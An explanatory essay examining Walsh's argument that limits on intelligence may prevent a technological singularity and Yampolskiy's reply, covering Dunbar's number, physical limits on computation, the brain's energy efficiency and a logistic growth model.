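# Walsh's limits-of-intelligence argument against the singularity and Yampolskiy's reply

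## The singularity and its limits before Walsh's paper

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become able to improve their own intelligence, do so repeatedly, and soon far surpass human intelligence. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether it could happen. One objection is that intelligence may have a ceiling that no machine can exceed, and that self-improving machines may reach it before they have improved much. Toby Walsh (2016), a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, made this one of six arguments against the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Roman Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near*, which appeared in a journal in 2018.

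The idea that Walsh and Yampolskiy argued about comes mainly from the statistician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early work, traces it to Good's writing as early as 1959, and notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. The version usually quoted is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

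"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the definition already assumes that some further improvement is possible. A machine that people built can produce better designs than people do only if a better machine is possible. The same assumption has to be made again for the second machine and the third. Good's argument gives no reason to think the supply of better machines is endless, or even large.

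Walsh's definition of the singularity is more exact than Good's and harder to satisfy. He defines it as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, and at which its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. A machine somewhat better than the best human at everything would not meet this definition. Walsh doubted the runaway growth, but he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, a forecast he repeated in the version of his paper that *AI Magazine* printed in 2017.

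### Growth and the choice of scale

Walsh added two mathematical remarks to his definition and called them quibbles, but both matter a good deal to the question of whether intelligence has an upper limit.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being finite or well defined. Walsh's example is 1/(1−t), which grows hyperbolically. It equals 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and is undefined at t = 1. Exponential functions have no such point. The function 2^t is 2 at t = 1, 1,024 at t = 10 and roughly 10^30 at t = 100, but its value and slope are finite at every t. Walsh pointed out that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, so they are not predicting a singularity in the mathematical sense.

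Some proponents did have the hyperbola in mind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) described a "speed explosion", an argument he traced to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1985. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The first design takes two years by the clock, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the infinite series is over in four years. With t in years, the speed at each handover is exactly 1/(1−t/4), which is Walsh's function with the time axis stretched. Chalmers immediately granted that physics forbids this from continuing forever, since even a classical universe with finite energy would stop it.

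So any ceiling on intelligence rules out hyperbolic growth to infinity, but it still allows exponential growth for a while. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, so if the ceiling were a thousand times the human level, everything in Walsh's definition could happen before growth stopped. Anyone who argues from limits against the singularity therefore has to show roughly where the ceiling is, not just that one exists.

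The other quibble is that the shape of the growth depends on the units. If a machine's measured intelligence goes 1, 2, 4, 8, the logarithm of that measure goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and the same history looks like linear progress. Walsh dealt with this by supposing that intelligence is measurable and grows exponentially on an "appropriate and reasonable scale", but he didn't propose one. Chalmers had made much the same concession six years earlier, when he wrote that for any measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore admitted only measures that fit our intuitive sense of who is much more intelligent than whom.

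Conversely, rescaling can make bounded progress look infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a world that contains only chess, where the optimal strategy is to search every line to the end of the game, though this search is far too large to carry out in practice. If the optimal player has an intelligence of 1 and the best available program at time t has intelligence t, the program's intelligence rises to 1 and stops. On a new scale of 1/(1−I), where I is intelligence on the old scale, the program's score goes to infinity as t approaches 1, even though its play is the same. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, since a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly better than a program at t.

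Rescaling a measure of intelligence doesn't change the ranking, so nobody beats the optimal player on any scale. The existence of a ceiling, in the sense of a best possible performer, is therefore fairly solid, but "orders of magnitude above human intelligence" means nothing until somebody picks the units. This is a problem for both sides, because they disagree mostly about how high the ceiling is.

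### Whether humans stand near the top

People objected to the singularity on grounds of limits well before 2016. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins from a collection of expert opinions on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*. Hawkins said that a computer that could design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, and that exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially. The page replies in one sentence, without figures, that physical limits exist but easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system.

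Chalmers gave a more careful version of Good's argument, in which each machine in a chain is more intelligent than its designer by at least some fixed step. The chain depends on an assumption he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He named an upper limit on intelligence as one way the thesis might fail, but noted that the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as superintelligence requires. If superintelligence means a hundredfold gain, and each generation improves on the last by 10%, then 49 generations are enough, and a failure of the thesis at the fiftieth would not affect the argument.

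A limit on intelligence would therefore be a serious problem for the singularity argument only if it were close to the human level. Chalmers considered the possibility that humans are already about as intelligent as any system could be, and found it implausible. He wrote that physics and the principles of computation may well set limits, but that there is little reason to think human cognition is approaching them, and that it would be surprising if evolution had come close to an upper bound just recently. He also considered a weaker possibility, that humans are at a local maximum, where greater intelligence is possible but there is no easy path to it. He answered that intelligence can vary in very many dimensions, which makes it less likely that every upward path is closed, and that a designer who sees a promising region some distance away can jump to it without going through the steps in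 between.

The point about evolution is an argument from coincidence and does not rely on I.Q. tests or brain measurements. It works well if the ceiling is unrelated to the history of the species, because then there is no reason for human intelligence to be near it. The argument is weaker if the ceiling itself slowed the growth of human intelligence, because humans would then be expected to be near it. It is a decent reason to doubt that the ceiling is low, but it falls short of proof.

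Chalmers worried more about diminishing returns, which he called perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Much more intelligent machines could still be possible by some other route, so a self-improving system that stalls is not, on its own, evidence that intelligence has reached its limit.

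The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that a series of shrinking improvements converges to a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum step, so the question is whether the proportionality thesis is true. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument that far-superhuman intelligence is possible, but added that even if humans were close to the best possible algorithms, machines could still be faster and more numerous. He asked readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the speed-up alone would be a factor of about 158 million. Whether such a being is more intelligent or only faster is partly a matter of definition, and Chalmers had earlier stipulated that extra speed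 does not count as extra intelligence, but its effect on the world would be hard to distinguish from that of superintelligence.

Hutter was less sure where humans stand. He used a formal measure that scores every agent from zero to one on its expected performance across all possible environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines could only approach it. Taken at face value, the measure makes intelligence bounded and an explosion impossible, though Hutter allowed that near the top a tiny difference in score might still decide who survives or holds power. Nobody has a good estimate of the human score. Hutter doubted that humans are near-optimal at achieving their goals, but said he could not rule it out.

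### Yampolskiy's list of 2015

A year before Walsh's paper, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected the known reasons why a self-improving program might have to stop improving. He focused on recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. Without this, the gains tend to run out. In his example, an optimising program applied to its own source code might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, then stop gaining speed after a few more passes. He knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement and said it had not been proven possible.

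Yampolskiy's list began with hardware. Every program has to run on a physical machine, and the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity limit how fast, densely and efficiently any machine can compute, including any future type of computer. He named half a dozen researchers who had calculated these limits, but left out their numbers as beyond the scope of his paper. He then argued that more complex systems need more components and hence more matter, so the amount of matter in the universe puts an upper limit on achievable intelligence. That step is loose, because a limit on matter does limit the amount of computation but doesn't determine how much intelligence a given amount of computation can yield.

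Yampolskiy thought software might present even bigger obstacles. He argued that intelligence is measured by the problems it can solve, and that some problems, such as checkers, can be solved completely. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that they had solved the game, and no amount of further intelligence can improve on a player that follows an optimal solution. Checkers has a task ceiling, a best performance that the task itself allows, and machines have already reached it. At the opposite extreme are problems that no computer can solve in general, such as deciding whether any given program will eventually halt. Between these extremes he placed problems that take too much computation to solve exactly. On the standard assumption that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, he expected better answers to come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

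Unsolvable problems are a weaker objection to the singularity than they may seem. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued against Chalmers that ordinary computers could never produce machines of a higher computational class, and so could never produce superintelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same computational class. If so, Einstein was far more intelligent than a mouse without being able to solve any uncomputable problem, and a machine could surpass Einstein by as much in the same way.

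Yampolskiy also reported Matt Mahoney's proof that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description that would reproduce the program. It grows slowly because anyone with the first program can get the nth by letting the process run n times, so a description needs only the first program and the number n. After a million generations, that number adds about twenty bits. Yampolskiy took this to imply that very little knowledge gain is possible in practice. That follows for a sealed system, but the limit does not apply to a program that takes in data from the outside world. Low complexity also does not rule out high performance at some tasks, since a short program can play perfect tic-tac-toe.

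Despite these obstacles, Yampolskiy concluded that there is plenty of room for improvement. He accepted that the upper bounds exist, but wrote that "we are currently probably very far from reaching them". He argued that self-improvement would not continue forever, but that a system that got anywhere near the bounds would still look like superintelligence to humans today. He cited a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky for this last point. Hutter had made a similar point about hardware, writing that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into an optimal computer would be a reasonable approximation to a true singularity.

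The conclusion fits some of Yampolskiy's limits better than others. "Very far" makes sense for physical limits, where one could in principle divide the maximum by what existing machines achieve, although he did not do so. In checkers the distance is zero, and for the halting problem the idea of distance does not apply, because no improvement brings a machine closer to a general solution. The paper contains no calculation to support the word "probably".

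Yampolskiy presented the same list and the same conclusion at a conference in Berlin in July 2015, under the title *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (artificial general intelligence). His reply to Walsh therefore largely restates work he had already published. He was open about this, calling the arguments similar and noting that he had posted his long paper on 23 February 2015 and that Walsh's was dated 20 February 2016. Walsh had cited neither Yampolskiy nor Hutter, and he had cited Chalmers for a remark about machine learning rather than for the passages on upper limits.

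## Walsh's argument from the limits of intelligence, 2016 to 2018

Walsh gave six arguments: that faster thinking is not better thinking, that human intelligence is not a natural starting point for runaway growth, that being good at a task is different from being good at self-improvement, that improvements bring diminishing returns, that intelligence may have limits, and that some problems are too hard for any computer. The argument from limits takes up two short paragraphs, which Walsh reprinted almost unchanged in *AI Magazine*.

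Walsh began with laws of physics that any thinking machine has to obey: nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly, or know for certain when a radioactive atom will decay. Only the speed of light has an obvious bearing on how well a machine can think. Light travels about 6 centimetres during one cycle of a processor that runs at 5 billion cycles a second, so the parts of a large computer can't communicate instantly. The other two laws restrict what anyone can find out about particles. A machine could be far better than people at medicine or chip design without being able to predict when an atom will decay.

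Walsh then conceded that the physical limits on an electronic or quantum machine are probably much higher than the biological and chemical limits on a brain. His argument therefore allows for machines much more intelligent than humans.

His case for a low ceiling therefore depends on emergent limits, which appear in the behaviour of complex systems but are not part of any basic law. His example was Dunbar's number, a supposed limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in a human social group. He reasoned that intelligence is also complex, so it may have an emergent limit too, and machines may reach it however quickly or slowly they improve.

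Walsh saw no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to the limit of intelligence, but he also saw little reason why any such limits are "necessarily far beyond our own intelligence". The word "necessarily" makes the second claim very weak. Someone who thinks the limit is almost certainly a million times the human level can agree that it isn't necessarily that high. Walsh's premises make a low limit possible, but they don't establish how probable it is. He had promised arguments for why a singularity is "improbable", and this one can't show that by itself.

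### Where the ceiling would have to be

Walsh's other claims narrow the range in which a ceiling on intelligence could prevent a singularity. Suppose a reasonable scale of intelligence gives the best human a score of 1. Walsh forecasts superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, which puts the ceiling above 1. His definition of the singularity refers to "orders of magnitude", which means a score of at least 100, so the ceiling prevents a singularity only if it lies between 1 and 100.

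Even a ceiling inside this window would allow a lot of growth. If it were at 90 times the human level, machines that started at the human level could double their intelligence six times, to 64 times that level, before the ceiling prevented another doubling. Six doublings in quick succession would look like runaway growth to anyone who lived through them. Walsh said he expected no runaway exponential growth, but a ceiling doesn't limit how fast intelligence grows before reaching it.

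Someone who knew only that the ceiling was above the human level might spread their belief evenly over factors of ten. The probability that the ceiling falls in the window would then be one half if they considered ceilings of up to ten thousand times the human level, but one fifth if they considered ceilings of up to ten billion times. The probability therefore depends on the choice of range, and Walsh's paper gives no basis for that choice.

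Another of Walsh's arguments counts against him here. He argued that human intelligence is no special tipping point by appealing to Copernicus and Darwin, who taught people that they are less special than they would like to believe. He described human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that runs from the cockroach through the mouse. If so, a ceiling only slightly above the human level would be an odd coincidence, which is close to Chalmers's earlier argument. This is a reason to expect a higher ceiling, but it doesn't rule out the window, because a hundred times the human level may not count as slightly above it.

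### Dunbar's number as a model

Dunbar's number is Walsh's only example of an emergent limit, so it matters how good an example it is. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar arrived at it by extrapolating from other primates. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, compared the average group size of 36 primate genera with their neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The best-fitting line was

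log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

where N is the average group size, C is the neocortex ratio and the logarithms are to base 10. The human neocortex takes up about 1,006 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres, so C is about 4.1 and N comes out at 148. The 95% confidence interval runs from 100 to 231, which is close to the range that Walsh gave.

The human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend the line well beyond his data. He acknowledged that statisticians frown on this but defended it as exploratory. He then looked for human groups of roughly the predicted size. In nine traditional societies with accurate census data, villages and clans averaged 148 people. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because such societies also have camps of 30 to 50 people and tribes of 500 to 2,500, and Dunbar had decided to check only whether any kind of group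 fitted the prediction.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the analysis with more data and with methods that allow for the resemblance between related species. Their Bayesian estimates of the average human group ranged from 69 to 109 people, and their least-squares estimates from 16 to 42. The 95% intervals stretched from 4 to 520 for the Bayesian estimates and from 2 to 336 for the least-squares estimates. They concluded that nobody can derive a cognitive limit on human groups in this way.

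They also pointed out that all these figures, including Dunbar's original one, are averages, not upper bounds. This is a problem for Walsh, who used the number as a limit. Dunbar had justified treating the average as the limit in 1993 by arguing that primate groups at their maximum size are unstable and about to split. That is reasonable for monkeys, but it is an extra assumption about how groups behave, and the regression does not confirm it.

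Dunbar replied the same month in an article for The Conversation, *Dunbar's number*. Ordinary least-squares regression assumes that the brain measurements contain no error. When they contain error, the fitted line is too flat and underestimates group size for species with large brains. He reported that one dataset gives 71 people by least squares and 158 by his preferred method, reduced major axis regression. The Stockholm researchers answered in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* that his method overcorrects. When they applied it to their own data, they got 290 people, or 404 using only monkeys and apes.

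Dunbar later gave a longer defence in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*. He argued that primates fall into four grades, each with its own line, and that the line for apes and humans predicts a group of 152, with an interval of 100 to 228. The observed average across 24 samples of human groups is 154. But humans are among the line's data points, so the prediction isn't independent. His equation for apes alone gives about 140, which is fairly close, but it rests on only four genera.

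Dunbar also objected that his critics had reported the wrong kind of interval. He gave a wide interval of 26 to 246 and a narrow one of 56 to 122 for an ordinary regression on his own data, and argued that the narrow one applies because the aim is to predict an average. This seems mistaken, because each data point is already the average for a genus, and these averages scatter around the line. A prediction for one more species has to allow for that scatter, which requires the wide interval.

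The dispute continues, and Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, still called the link between group size and neocortex size extremely robust. He may be right, and he has separate evidence that many human networks have around 150 members, but neither point shows that the human brain imposes a limit of 150. Walsh's example is weaker than he seems to have realised, though his argument needs only one real emergent limit, and there might be a better example.

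The more serious difficulty, even if Dunbar is right about everything, is that his limit differs between species with different brains. In his equation, doubling the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain multiplies the predicted group size by 2^3.389, or about 10. If machine intelligence had a limit of this kind, engineers could raise it by building a bigger machine. Walsh's argument requires a limit that holds for every machine anyone could build.

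Dunbar's theory includes a case in which a species got past such a limit. Other primates hold their groups together by grooming, and he calculated that this would take an intolerable amount of time in groups as large as human ones. He suggested that language evolved as a more efficient way to bond. If he is right, our ancestors overcame a limit on group size by changing how they bonded, and machines might overcome a limit on intelligence in a similar way. The analogy supports only the more modest point that a complex system can have limits nobody would have deduced from physics, so nobody can rule out such limits for machines in advance.

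### Diminishing returns and hard problems

Diminishing returns can also keep intelligence bounded, but they don't require a ceiling. Walsh's example was a system in which each generation improves by half as much as the last. If it starts at 1 and first gains 1/2, its intelligence approaches

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

and after ten generations it stands at 1.999. It never gets beyond a doubling, as Walsh said. As in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, the process runs out without any outside limit, and a different design might do better. A ceiling would stop every design, and improvements might show no sign of shrinking until a machine reached it.

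Shrinking gains don't always add up to a finite total. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, though it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. Walsh observed that most AI systems so far had shown diminishing returns, but whether this implies a bound depends on how fast the returns diminish. He wrote only that the overall change "could be bounded".

Walsh also mentioned what Paul Allen, the cofounder of Microsoft, called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to make progress. Walsh worried that the problems a machine has to solve to become more intelligent might get harder faster than the machine gets better. This too could stall progress well below any ceiling.

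Walsh's last argument, about computational complexity, is more closely related to the argument from limits, and he remarked that complexity may be one of the fundamental limits he had in mind. Exponential growth in computing power is not enough for some algorithms. For example, a program that finds the best route through n places by checking every possible order has n! orders to check, which is n × (n−1) × (n−2) × ... × 1. Going from 20 places to 21 multiplies the work by 21. A computer that doubled in speed every year would need more than four years to make up for that increase, and more than six to make up for going from 100 places to 101.

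In practice nobody would solve the problem that way. Walsh acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI often gets by with heuristics, or rules of thumb. But he argued that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't find good approximate solutions to some classes of problems. These limits are more concrete than an analogy with friendship groups. However, Chalmers's answer about uncomputable problems applies here too, since a machine that can't solve such problems could still far surpass people. Complexity therefore gives no particular reason to place the ceiling between 1 and 100.

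### What *2062* added

Walsh returned to the singularity in his 2018 popular book, *2062: The World That AI Made*, which contains ten arguments according to a review on Mal Warwick on Books. His forecast had become more cautious. UNSW (2018) reported that he considered 2062 the year AI would match human intelligence, and in an excerpt on Scroll.in he wrote that this would take at least half a century and perhaps more than a century. He still expected people to build machines superior to themselves, so his argument still required a limit on intelligence above the human level.

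In the same excerpt, Walsh discussed the tipping point, the level of intelligence at which self-improvement takes off. He thought it unlikely to be below the human level, because people could then probably simulate such a machine today and start the process. It could be well above the human level, in which case people might not be clever enough to build the first machine that could take off. The argument from limits could therefore also succeed if the tipping point were above the ceiling. If the tipping point were at 1,000 on the earlier scale and the ceiling at 500, no singularity could happen, even though the ceiling would be far outside the window. But the tipping point is also unknown, and Walsh offered no evidence about where it is.

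Other parts of the book make a low ceiling look less likely. Walsh (2019), in *2062*, the German edition, listed the advantages that computers have over brains. A human memory has to fit inside a skull, and the width of the birth canal keeps skulls from getting bigger, whereas engineers can simply add memory to a computer. Neurons fire fewer than 100 times a second, and processors run at 5 billion cycles. The brain uses about 20 of the body's 100 watts and has no spare energy to draw on, while a laptop can use 60 watts and send any further work to a data centre. (One of his comparisons is off by a factor of ten. Seven billion brains at 20 watts each use 140 gigawatts, not 14, so the 200 gigawatts he gave for the world's computers was only about 1.4 times as much.)

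Walsh also wrote that only the laws of physics limit the performance of computers. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion of emergent limits, but it may not contradict it, because he was discussing speed and had always maintained that speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent. But the list explains why human intelligence might have stopped growing where it did, and none of the causes on it apply to machines. If childbirth and a shortage of energy stopped human brains from growing, the human level is poor evidence about where machines would have to stop.

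## Yampolskiy's reply of 2018 and the distance to the physical limits

Yampolskiy answered the argument from limits in a single paragraph, published in the journal *Information* in July 2018 and only slightly changed from the 2017 preprint. He wrote that physical and theoretical limits to intelligence "definitely exist" but "may be far beyond our capacity to attain in practice". If so, he reasoned, the limits would not affect what people see, and machine intelligence would still appear to explode. He supported this with points about changing physical constants and the expansion of the universe. He concluded that whether a self-improving system will run into a limit is an open question.

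Yampolskiy's reply is about as cautious as Walsh's own argument. He says only that the limits may be "beyond our capacity to attain", not that they are far above the human level. The reply works only if the limits are high, and a limit can be out of reach without being high. In Walsh's halving series, for example, the machine's intelligence never reaches 2, but growth that stays below 2 is not an explosion.

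Yampolskiy also misses the most important part of Walsh's argument. Walsh had already conceded that the physical limits are probably high, and he based his case for a low ceiling on emergent limits. Yampolskiy quotes Walsh's opening remark about fundamental limits in the universe but mentions neither emergent limits nor Dunbar's number. Perhaps he meant "theoretical limits" to include emergent ones, but he gives no reason to think that an emergent limit would be far away.

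### Constants that change

Yampolskiy suggested that physical constants may be changing and said, without citing a source, that somebody had demonstrated this for some of them. He added that intelligence might improve more slowly than the constants change, apparently meaning that the limit would keep moving away from the machine.

Physicists have looked hardest for changes in the fine-structure constant, a pure number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Bronnikov, Ivashchuk and Khruschov (2025), in *The fine structure constant*, reviewed the searches and reported no confirmed long-term change in any laboratory. The one positive result comes from John Webb's group in Australia, which studied how distant matter absorbed light from quasars billions of years ago. Data from a telescope in Hawaii suggested that the constant used to be lower by about one part in 100,000,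 while data from a telescope in Chile suggested that it was slightly higher. The group concluded that the constant varies with direction in the sky. Other researchers suspect an instrumental error, and the group still defends its result, so "demonstrated" was too strong a word in 2018 and still is.

Atomic clocks now give much tighter bounds. Lide, Hardin and Sanner (2026), in *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts*, compared two transitions in a ytterbium ion that respond differently to the fine-structure constant, so that a drift in the constant would appear as a drift in the ratio of the two frequencies. Combining their measurement with earlier ones, they found a change of 2.4 ± 2.7 parts in 10^19 per year, which is consistent with zero. Even at 5 parts in 10^19 per year, a change of 1% would take 2 × 10^16 years, more than a million times the age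 of the universe. (Two of the best measurements of the constant itself, from 2018 and 2020, do differ by about one part in a billion. But a real change of that size in two years would be about a billion times faster than the clocks allow, so the disagreement must come from the measurements.)

Yampolskiy's point would fail even if Webb's group were right. The fastest drift in the group's results is about one part in 10^15 per year. A machine whose intelligence grew more slowly than that would need nearly 700 trillion years to double it. Such a machine might never reach its limit, but that wouldn't be an intelligence explosion. The drift could also lower the limit.

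### The expanding universe

Yampolskiy also draws an analogy with the expansion of the universe. Some regions move apart faster than light, so even a traveller at the speed of light would "never hit a threshold" ("limit/edge" in the preprint). A self-improving machine might likewise never reach its limit.

Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), which Yampolskiy lists among his references, examines how this expansion affects computing and supports the opposite conclusion. Because the expansion is accelerating, anything beyond a certain distance, the horizon, recedes faster than light, and nobody here can ever reach it. Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilisation that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The radiation can return only from within half the distance to the horizon, a region with an eighth of the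 volume, and it loses seven eighths of its energy to the expansion on the way. That leaves 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

The expansion also gives space a minimum temperature, and processing a bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing the available energy by kT ln 2 gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the entire future. Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years. A doubling every 18 months for 600 years makes 400 doublings, and 2^400 is about 2.6 × 10^120.

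So the expansion creates a limit on computation rather than removing one. The traveller never reaches an edge because most of the universe has moved out of range, and a machine can't use matter and energy it can't reach. But Krauss and Starkman's limit is so high that it supports Yampolskiy's conclusion much better than his analogy does. Walsh's definition of the singularity requires about seven doublings of intelligence, and this limit leaves room for 400 doublings of computing power.

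### From a kilogram of matter to a brain

A limit on the whole future of the universe says little about a machine that somebody might build. The physicist Seth Lloyd, another of the researchers whom Yampolskiy named without giving their numbers, calculated a limit for a single computer. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could possibly run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The system can therefore perform at most

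2E/πħ

operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't help, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. One kilogram of matter contains mc^2, or 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

Such a machine is unlikely to be built. It would have to convert its entire mass into energy, and its memory would resemble a plasma at a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would release 4 × 10^26 watts of heat, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd warned that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, a later paper that accounts for gravity, lowers the bound by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

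Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful here. A one-kilogram computer could perform about 10^40 operations a second if most of its atomic nuclei each stored one bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic operations.

The brain's side of the comparison is less certain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the answer. He gave most weight to the method that adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms, mainly the signals that cross its synapses. That method gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) a second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gave a chance of under 10% that more than 10^21 is needed.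 He described the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

Dividing 10^40 by 10^15 gives a gap of 25 orders of magnitude. The units don't quite match, because a floating-point operation consists of many simple logical ones. But even assuming ten thousand logical operations per floating-point operation and Carlsmith's pessimistic estimate of 10^21 for the brain, the gap is still 15 orders of magnitude. Yampolskiy therefore didn't need the word "may" for a claim about raw speed. But we can't infer from this gap that intelligence would increase in anything like the same proportion as computing.

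### The dispute over the brain's energy efficiency

Energy is a tighter constraint than speed. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. That is 6.7 million erasures for each operation in Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, which suggests that the brain uses far more energy than physics requires.

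In *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post, Jacob Cannell calculated that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit for a computer of its size. He was disputing the view, which he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap is about six orders of magnitude. With a gap that large, hardware could improve about a millionfold after machines matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might bring that improvement quickly. If Cannell is right, engineers who matched the brain would already have used up most of the available improvement, and any takeoff would be slower.

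He argued that Landauer's figure applies to a bit that comes out wrong half the time, and that a reliable bit needs up to 50 times as much energy. He treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to pass a bit along, and concluded that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He also argued that synapses multiply signals in analog form, which takes about 100,000 charge carriers for the equivalent of 8-bit precision and adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. He put the brain's total consumption at about 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the sum of these two minimums.

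The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics requires none of this extra energy. A computer can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, however reliable the bit is, and has to lose only Landauer's minimum. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive could drift through space with its data without using any. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers with at most 16 erasures. If each of Carlsmith's 10^15 operations were such a multiplication, the brain would be using about 400,000 times the minimum energy. Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations gives a factor between 4,000 and 40 million.

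Cannell answered that he had meant only ordinary computers, and that these do lose the whole energy of each bit. Machines that don't erase information can in principle avoid the Landauer energy loss altogether, as Charles Bennett showed in 1973, but Cannell doubted that anyone would make them practical soon. He accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

The tile model described even ordinary wires poorly. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the outcome of a small prize contest on the dispute. One entrant calculated that a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long could carry 160 billion bits a second while losing about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, pointed out that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at practically the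 same time, so no chain of tiles copies a bit from one to the next. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, came to think the model was probably invalid.

The critics have the stronger argument about physics. Cannell may still be right that the brain is hard to beat with present engineering, because the wires in real chips lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. But a better wire or a reversible processor would remove that limit, so it isn't a ceiling in Walsh's sense.

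Even if the brain did as much work per joule as physics allows, machines could do more by using more joules. A supply of 100 megawatts would run five million brains at 20 watts each. Cannell himself expected "crazy transformative" progress, with a singularity in about 2048, but he disputed that it would happen overnight.

### Growth under a distant ceiling

Yampolskiy's claim about appearances is easy to test with a simple model. Let I be the intelligence of a machine, with the human level at 1, and let K be the ceiling. The logistic equation, a standard description of growth towards a limit, is

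dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K)

where r is the growth rate in the absence of a ceiling. The term in brackets is the fraction of that rate that remains, and it falls to one half when I reaches K/2. A machine that starts at the human level gets there after one doubling if K is 4, and after about nine doublings if K is 1,000. The table shows the machine's intelligence when r is set so that unlimited growth would double it every year.

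| Years | No ceiling | K = 1,000 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 4.0 |

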